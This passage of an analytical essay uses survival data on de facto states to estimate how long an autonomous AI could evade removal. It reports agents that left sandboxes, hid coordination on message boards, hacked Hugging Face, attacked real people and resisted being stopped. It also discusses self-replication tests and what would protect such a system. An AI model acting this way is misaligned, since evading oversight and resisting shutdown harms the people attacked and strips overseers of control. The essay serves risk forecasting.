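| Eritrea | Ethiopia's new rulers accepted its right to decide, 1991 | 1993 | The victorious separatists |
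| East Timor | Vote for independence and Indonesia's withdrawal, 1999 | 2002 | The United Nations |
| Kosovo | Serbian forces withdrew, 1999 | 2008 | The United Nations and new local institutions |
| South Sudan | Peace agreement with a promised referendum, 2005 | 2011 | A southern government set up under the agreement |

Institutions grew during these periods because independence had become likely or because the parent state had left. In the model, these cases appear as territories that had many institutions and then became states. In his governance study, Florea uses each factor's value from the year before, a common precaution against this kind of error, but a one-year lag does not help when the interim lasted two to nine years.

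The recognition count has the same problem. It ranges from 0 to 190 in that study, but an entity that lacks general recognition could not have 190 recognitions. The highest values probably come from the year in which an entity had already become a state.

Florea's governance study also shows that institutions depend on safety. De facto states with peacekeepers had about 2.6 more institutions than those without, after allowing for other factors, and each extra type of foreign military support went with about 0.4 more political institutions. The number of institutions also rose with age, by about one every eighteen years. A survival model compares entities at the same age, so age alone does not distort it. But a territory that expects an attack has less reason to set up a central bank, so the number of institutions may partly measure how secure its leaders feel.

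### Patrons choose whom to support

Patrons choose which de facto states to support, and if they prefer those that are likely to survive anyway, their support will look more useful than it is. Suppose ten sturdy de facto states each have a 1% chance of ending each year and ten fragile ones each have a 5% chance. Patrons support ten of the twenty, and their support has no effect.

| | Sturdy | Fragile | Average chance of ending within a year |
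|---|---|---|---|
| With a patron | 8 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Without a patron | 2 | 8 | 4.2% |

If patron support had no effect but patrons tended to back sturdy entities, a researcher who did not know which entities were sturdy would conclude that support cut the risk by more than half. If patrons tended to back fragile entities, the same support would appear to more than double the risk.

Patrons back both strong and weak de facto states. Russia became Abkhazia's protector only after Abkhazia had survived for several years, whereas France armed Biafra when it was close to collapse. The errors these choices introduce could cancel out, which is one possible reason Kenwick and Lemke found that foreign support made no difference. Control variables help only if they capture what the patron saw when it made its choice, and no data set records that.

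A patron's support can also change faster than yearly data show. When its relations with a client reach a crisis, a patron may keep sending money and weapons for some time after it has decided not to fight. Caspersen and Gueudet (2024), in *No longer what you used to be*, use archives and interviews to examine how clients respond to such crises. They compare Republika Srpska's crisis with Serbia after the Dayton agreement and Nagorno-Karabakh's with Armenia.

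### The statehood result and Kosovo

Kosovo is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that military support lowers the chance of statehood. NATO forced Serbian troops out in 1999 and then stayed to protect the territory. No other de facto state on Florea's list received military help on that scale from so many great powers. Kosovo is also one of only four that he counts as having become states.

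Kosovo's effect on the result depends on how it is coded. Florea's governance study records peacekeepers separately from military support. If NATO's troops count as peacekeepers, Kosovo may look like a territory that became a state with modest foreign backing, which would wrongly strengthen the finding. If they count as military support, Kosovo is an exception to the finding and one of only four cases of statehood. If Kosovo does not count as a state, only three cases remain.

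In two of the other three cases, the separatists received little foreign military help when they most needed it. The Eritreans won with captured weapons and Ethiopian allies, and no state gave the guerrillas in East Timor many weapons. Southern Sudan received help from neighbouring countries, but it gained independence through a treaty.

The index treats all patrons alike, and Kosovo suggests that this omits the most important difference between them. If great powers follow one another in recognising new states, as Coggins argues, American support offers a route to statehood that Turkish or Armenian support does not. Most of the heavily supported entities in Florea's data were clients of Russia, Turkey or Armenia, so it might be more accurate to conclude that support from those three countries did not lead to general recognition.

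### What the model would have said about Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a useful test because it still existed when Florea's data ended in 2011 and Azerbaijan retook it in 2023. In 2011 it would have scored at or near the maximum for military support, since Armenia supplied weapons, officers, training and thousands of soldiers. It had a president, a parliament, courts, a foreign ministry, schools, police and its own taxes, but no UN member recognised it.

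According to Florea's results, support as strong as Karabakh's made both an agreement and statehood less likely. Karabakh's institutions made statehood somewhat more likely, and the four main factors gave no reason to expect reconquest. Its lack of recognition might have raised the estimated risk, but Transnistria and Somaliland were also unrecognised. The most natural forecast was that Karabakh would remain as it was, and this was correct for nine years.

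The model would also have given a misleading forecast after Armenia's post-2020 withdrawal. In Florea's results, less support is associated with a higher chance of an agreement or statehood, so lowering the support score would have raised the odds of two outcomes that did not happen.

Kenwick and Lemke's results do slightly better. Azerbaijan's president faced very few limits on his power, and a leader who scores 2 on the Polity scale is about 80% more likely to reconquer in a given year than one who scores 6. On that basis, Karabakh would have seemed in more danger than Transnistria and Abkhazia. But several of the other parent states, including China and Morocco, were also autocracies, and Azerbaijan's rivalry with Armenia suggested a lower risk.

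Azerbaijan's growing military advantage and its estimate of what Armenia and Russia would do mattered more than any of these factors, and neither model measures them directly. Vartanyan concluded, in a piece published by the De facto states research unit, that good government hardly affects a de facto state's survival. That is compatible with Florea's results, which showed no significant link between institutions and reconquest.

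### Whether the number of great powers matters

Mylonas argues that where de facto states arise, and whether they survive or win recognition, depends on how many great powers dominate the world. When there are two, as in the Cold War, each shields its own bloc. When there is only one, as in the 1990s, its allies remain safe but the countries of the defeated bloc become vulnerable. Almost half of the de facto states that emerged after the Cold War came from the collapse of the Soviet Union.

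He thinks recognition becomes possible either when one bloc is so dominant that its support is enough, or when the great powers agree to accept changes in each other's spheres of influence. Eritrea, East Timor and South Sudan all gained recognition when the United States had no equal.

This plausibly explains where de facto states arise, but it is a weak test of how long they last. The number of great powers has changed perhaps once or twice since 1945, so its effect can't be separated from those of the other changes around 1991, including the spread of UN peacekeeping. Florea's and Kursani's lists also lead to different conclusions about whether survival became easier.

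Mylonas also predicts when a patron will annex its client. He expects a patron that wants a buffer or a way to destabilise a rival to leave the territory as it is. A patron has more reason to annex if the parent state, with foreign backing, might be strong enough to retake the territory, because after annexation the parent would have to fight the patron itself. He wrote this in early 2019 with Crimea in mind. The prediction fits Russia's long refusal to annex Transnistria and its annexation of Donetsk and Luhansk in September 2022, when Ukraine was advancing with Western weapons. He also thought Kosovo was likely to join the United Nations, but it has not.

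Recent work has focused on particular relationships rather than larger regressions. *Great Power Competition, Clientelism, and De Facto States* (Marandici 2024) compares the Russia–Transnistria–Moldova triangle with the United States–Taiwan–China triangle to examine how far a client can act independently of its patron. An article by Shpend Kursani and Eiki Berg, listed among the University of Tartu's 2025 publications, examines how frozen conflicts end and distinguishes between peace, war and a continued status quo.

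The De facto states research unit's *Overview of 2025* (2026) reports that de facto states largely kept their status quo that year, amid rivalry among the United States, Russia and China. The world may be moving towards three or more competing great powers, and there is no post-1945 record of how de facto states fare under such conditions. Mylonas leaves open whether China will keep defending territorial integrity or start sponsoring breakaway regions in rival states.

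## What the record implies for forecasting an autonomous AI's survival

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has run outside human control for long enough to provide a survival rate, so a forecaster has to estimate one from other cases. De facto states are a candidate because they too persist against the wishes of a stronger party with a legal claim to them, but the estimate varies widely depending on which of them the forecaster picks.

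### The scenario and who takes the parent state's place

An autonomous AI here means one that keeps operating without, or against, the authority of its developer and of any state. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "rogue AI" for a system that operates outside human control in ways that its developers or users did not intend. A United Nations scientific panel set a higher threshold in September 2026. The panel speaks of loss of control when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. A system that its developer can stop at will lasts only until somebody notices it, but one that passes the panel's threshold lasts until somebody finds a way to remove it.

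Several parties would share the parent state's role. The developer owns the model and can normally stop any copy on its own machines. Governments can order companies to act and can seize equipment on their soil. The owners of any other computers the system uses can remove it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) accordingly address both governments and developers in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They want governments, for instance, to help protect model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model.

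De facto states rarely face an opponent as divided as the one some AI agents faced in July 2026. Georgia knows where Abkhazia is and that retaking it would be Georgia's job. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, fought off the agents before it knew whose they were. OpenAI, which was running them and could have stopped them, had not yet linked them to the attack.

The four endings have rough counterparts for an autonomous AI. Forcible reintegration corresponds to shutting down every copy, and peaceful reintegration to returning the system to its developer's control. Annexation corresponds to a government or criminal group taking command of it, and recognition to legal permission to act on its own account.

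### The choice of comparison class

The established de facto states in Florea's data ended at a rate of about 2.1% a year, while the territorial contenders that Kenwick and Lemke followed ended at about 6.7% a year. Florea's rate cannot apply to a new autonomous AI because it would not yet have passed his 24-month threshold.

Kursani's list of contested states has no such minimum, so it gives a rough rate of endings for the early years. Five of his 30 cases ended within two years. The 30 cases existed for a combined total of about 56 years in that period (two years each for 25 cases and about six years in total for the other five), so the rate was 5 ÷ 56, or about 9% a year. The other 13 endings came in the remaining 366 case-years, a rate of about 3.6% a year.

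Even 9% is probably far too low, because separatists who declare a state and lose it within weeks seldom appear on any list. If, for every listed case, k unlisted ones collapsed in their first year, the share of all attempts that survives is the listed share divided by 1 + k.

| Comparison class | Yearly rate of ending | Still existing after one year | Still existing after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
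| De facto states that have already lasted two years (Florea) | 2.1% | 98% | 90% |
| Territorial contenders (Kenwick and Lemke) | 6.7% | 93% | 71% |
| Contested states from their first day (Kursani) | 9% for two years, then 3.6% | 91% | 74% |
| The same, with one unlisted collapse per listed case | Not constant | 46% | 37% |
| The same, with nine unlisted collapses per listed case | Not constant | 9% | 7% |

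A new autonomous AI belongs in the lower rows, and nobody knows k.

None of these figures is a forecast. They assume that an autonomous AI already exists, so they leave out the chance that one ever will. They also come from governments with soldiers and taxpayers, and nobody has shown that software fails at similar rates. An estimate taken from one row of the table depends more on the choice of reference class than on the statistical uncertainty within that class. Florea's confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.3% a year implies a five-year survival rate of 85% to 94%, whereas moving down the table lowers the rate from 90% to 7%.

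A year may also be the wrong unit, since the AI incidents of 2026 ran for days or weeks.

### How long the incidents of 2026 lasted

The best-documented incident involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Many of the AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

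- 12 May: during a training run, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal service. Such messages grew into a shared board.
- 26 May: an agent reached the open internet without permission.
- 4–8 July: heavy agent activity brought the service down. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and agents started a new one on 8 July.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
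- 19 July: a security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

How long the incident lasts depends on what counts as the entity, much as South Sudan can count as one de facto state or two.

| What counts as the entity | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | About 2.5 days |
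| The second message board | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Both boards as a single case | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days |

The figure of two and a half days comes from Hindustan Times. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its account of the campaign's duration after publishing a technical reconstruction, so early reports may give a different length. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public account of that period comes mainly from OpenAI, which consulted the security firm CrowdStrike.

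Treating the 68 days as one lifespan gives a hazard of about 1.5% a day, and at that rate fewer than one such case in a hundred would last a year. But a single ending is too little data to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the chance of lasting a year runs from almost zero to 87%.

The 68 days are also a poor guide to how long an AI could survive when people are trying to remove it. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. The incident therefore shows how long a large company took to recognise a problem on its own machines.

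The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reacted faster to an incident in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, not counting the time the agents had already been active.

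Asking a system to stop may not work. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 kept attacking a real software project during an AISI test that summer. Anthropic found it very difficult to stop the model, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. This gives little support for expecting an autonomous AI to end the way a de facto state does when it returns peacefully, though Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to such behaviour.

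Public knowledge of the incidents lagged well behind the events, as dates from the same timeline show.

| Incident | Took place | Became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 to 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 14 weeks |
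| Suspected AI agents try to hack a Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 16 to 18 weeks |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |

These gaps show how slowly incidents come to light. Anthropic found three intrusions by its models only when it went back through more than 141,000 evaluation runs. But the gaps don't measure how long an AI survived. The false tip, for instance, was a single act by a model that was filling in web forms.

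Lists of de facto states omit attempts that collapsed quickly, so they overstate how long such states last. A list of AI incidents has the opposite bias. It omits any system that nobody has found, so it overstates how quickly such episodes end. Survival analysis would treat an undiscovered system as a censored case, but an incident list has no entry for it. No evidence suggests that such a system is running.

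Critics quoted in the press blame the companies' security lapses for many of the incidents. If the critics are right, the 2026 cases resemble secessions from a parent state that had neglected its army. Companies can fix such lapses much faster than Azerbaijan rebuilt its forces, and OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring. In that case, future episodes could be shorter, unless the models improve faster than the safeguards.

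### Tests of whether a model could persist alone

Running unnoticed on a developer's computers is easier than running elsewhere. AISI's RepliBench benchmark measures the abilities an AI would need to run elsewhere. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, replicating onto other computers and persisting there for long periods. Persistence comes closest to survival in the sense used for de facto states. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that none of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to persist for long periods.

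AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes self-replication capability as increasing fast. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats this caveat. The UK government, which funds the institute, was more cautious in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, warning readers not to treat the findings as a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk.

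Models complete individual stages of replication more often than the whole sequence partly because the success rates multiply. If replication requires four independent stages and a model completes each 80% of the time, it completes all four 41% of the time. At 95% a stage, it completes all four 81% of the time, so a modest improvement in each stage can double the success rate of the sequence. The calculation leaves out defenders, who are absent from simplified tests and would respond once they noticed the first copy.

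According to the British announcement of December 2025, no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later AISI found the ten runs with unsanctioned attacks. A forecast needs to account for both what a model can do on request and how often it will do something nobody requested, and tests of the first do not measure the second.

Anthropic's forecasts are more alarming. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in October 2026 the company projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that such systems would be hard to shut down. In its tests, small models managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence, and stronger models completed it only when researchers removed some of the security obstacles. Anthropic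 said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

The other forecast is by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents like the one in July could be capable of a lasting takeover of the internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Both forecasts come from one company, so they are not independent. Both concern what AI systems will be able to do, and neither gives the chance that a system would survive an organised effort to remove it.

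### The predictors, one by one

Most things that help or harm de facto states have some counterpart for an AI, but few are easy to measure.

| Predictor | Possible counterpart | Measurable? | Effect on survival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protector | Someone who knowingly hosts the system and refuses to give it up | Partly, once investigators locate it | Longer | Moderate |
| Rivals who gain from its survival | Governments that decline to help remove it | Poorly | Probably longer | Low |
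| The cost of using force | Damage from shutting down the machines it uses | Roughly, by scenario | Longer | Fairly high |
| Internal division | Agents or copies that work against one another | Yes, from activity logs | Unclear | Low |
| Recognition | None of any substance | No | None to estimate | Not applicable |
| Services others depend on | Users and systems that would lose something | Yes | Longer, for a time | Low |

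The best protection for a de facto state was a patron ready to send troops. An AI's protector would supply computers, electricity and money and resist demands to switch the AI off, which would almost certainly help it survive longer. But if the protector also gave the orders, the AI would no longer be autonomous, because it would operate under someone's authority, as Donetsk did once Russia had annexed it. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether to count such an AI as a survivor. The agents in the July and AISI incidents had no protector, because although OpenAI and AISI were supplying the computers, neither approved of what the agents were doing with them.

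In Kenwick and Lemke's data, contenders were less likely to rejoin a parent state that had foreign rivals. One of their examples is Gaza under Hamas, where they argue that Iranian support effectively ruled out a negotiated reintegration. A government might likewise refuse to share evidence or seize equipment if a runaway AI was damaging its rival. The comparison is limited because a breakaway province seldom threatens its parent's rivals, whereas an AI that spread through computer networks could harm any country. Private actors also do not always follow national rivalries. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the July attack with the help of an openly available Chinese model.

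Rivalry would matter most while nobody knew who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise from October 2025, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attackers correctly proved to be a key need in shaping the international response. False alarms are part of the problem. After disruptions at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK.

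The cost of using force has the clearest counterpart. Vermeer examined three responses to a globally distributed AI that threatened catastrophe, choosing ones that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear detonations in space could damage electronics over wide areas. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 of them, and other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for an attack.
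- A global internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete.
- Specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system would be more targeted, but they remain speculative and could themselves escape control.

He concluded that none is likely to be reliable, and that prevention therefore matters most. His paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. The July incident required only stopping evaluation runs and a security clean-up at the companies involved. Removing a system can thus cause anything from almost no disruption to a national disaster, depending heavily on how far it has spread.

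In the bargaining example, a ceasefire left the government with 50 of the territory's 100 points, so removal would not be worth more than 50 points even if success were certain. Vermeer considers only systems so dangerous that leaving them alone could be worth nothing to a government. In that case, the government should accept a cost of 50 points once the chance of success exceeds 50%. An AI that is only a nuisance might therefore survive longer than a catastrophic one that is equally hard to remove.

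The July evidence on internal division is unusually detailed because investigators could read the agents' messages and much of their reasoning. The agents divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a swarm, but they also got in one another's way. OpenAI quotes one complaint that others had ignored requests to pause and were blocking a queue. Uncoordinated activity had already caused the July outage, and the repair wiped out their first message board. Disunity made this group easier to disrupt, as it did in Krajina. It might make independent copies harder to disrupt, because removing one would leave the rest. Forecasters can use logs to judge how well agents cooperate, but they cannot yet say what that implies for survival.

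Recognition can be left out, because its benefits presuppose a population that a government represents.

Providing services is a more plausible source of protection. Florea argues that de facto states set up courts, schools and hospitals partly to gain legitimacy, recruits and resources, although such institutions do not clearly prevent reconquest. A researcher could count the users and businesses that would lose something if an AI disappeared. OpenAI's response in July does not test this effect, because the model chiefly responsible was internal and quarantining its weights took nothing away from customers. Withdrawing a widely used system would be more expensive. But customers could often switch to a supervised version or a competitor's product, as Moldova found other suppliers of electricity when Transnistria could no longer provide it. Such dependence might prolong a system's survival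 by weeks or months rather than decades.

The record of de facto states gives little support for adding the AI's own capability to the list and putting it first, as many people would. Lemke's *How States Die*, which covers both recognised states and territorial contenders, finds that strength is unrelated to state death and that victories in conflict are not associated with longer survival. Applying this to software would be rash, because a model cannot run at all without computing power, whereas a weak government still has ministers and villages. Capability may work as a threshold, which the AISI and Anthropic tests are meant to locate. Once a system has passed it, other people's decisions may matter more.

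### The objection that an AI has no territory and no people

De facto states and territorial contenders have territory and people by definition, and an autonomous AI would have neither. Critics can argue that the comparison therefore leaves out most of what explained how the cases ended. Separatist governments last partly because residents identify with them, serve in their armies and pay their taxes. They rejoin the parent state by agreement when autonomy offers those residents something. Outsiders sometimes restrain a parent state because they fear for civilians. An AI would have no residents to fight for it, accept a settlement or arouse sympathy abroad, which suggests that it would fall sooner.

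By contrast, the lack of territory could help an AI survive. Unlike Biafra and Krajina, it would have no capital to defend. Kenwick and Lemke find that state forces kill or capture more than 13% of contenders' leaders, but a system that exists in many copies has no leader to capture. Guerrilla movements or malicious software may be better comparisons. Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, still infected many machines a decade later, although its makers had long since stopped using it. It persisted because owners did not update their computers, which has little to do with patrons or recognition.

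The best argument for applying these cases to an AI, which has no population, is that their main mechanism does not require one. A parent state attacked when it expected to win without unacceptable losses and did not expect anyone to intervene. Whoever had to remove an AI would weigh the same things. An AI also depends on physical places, because the computers it uses are in some country, belong to someone and use electricity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the July incident in almost territorial terms when he told a conference that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure (Hindustan Times).

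This reply justifies asking who would protect an autonomous AI, what it would take to remove it and who would have to cooperate, because the answers to those questions explained much about Karabakh and Krajina. It does not justify applying the rates of 2%, 7% or 9% a year to AI, since they depend on how armies, electorates and foreign ministries behave. Rates for AI systems would have to come from records of AI systems that give the dates when each episode started, was discovered and ended. OpenAI has published all three dates for July. For Google's three intrusions, the public timeline gives only the month.
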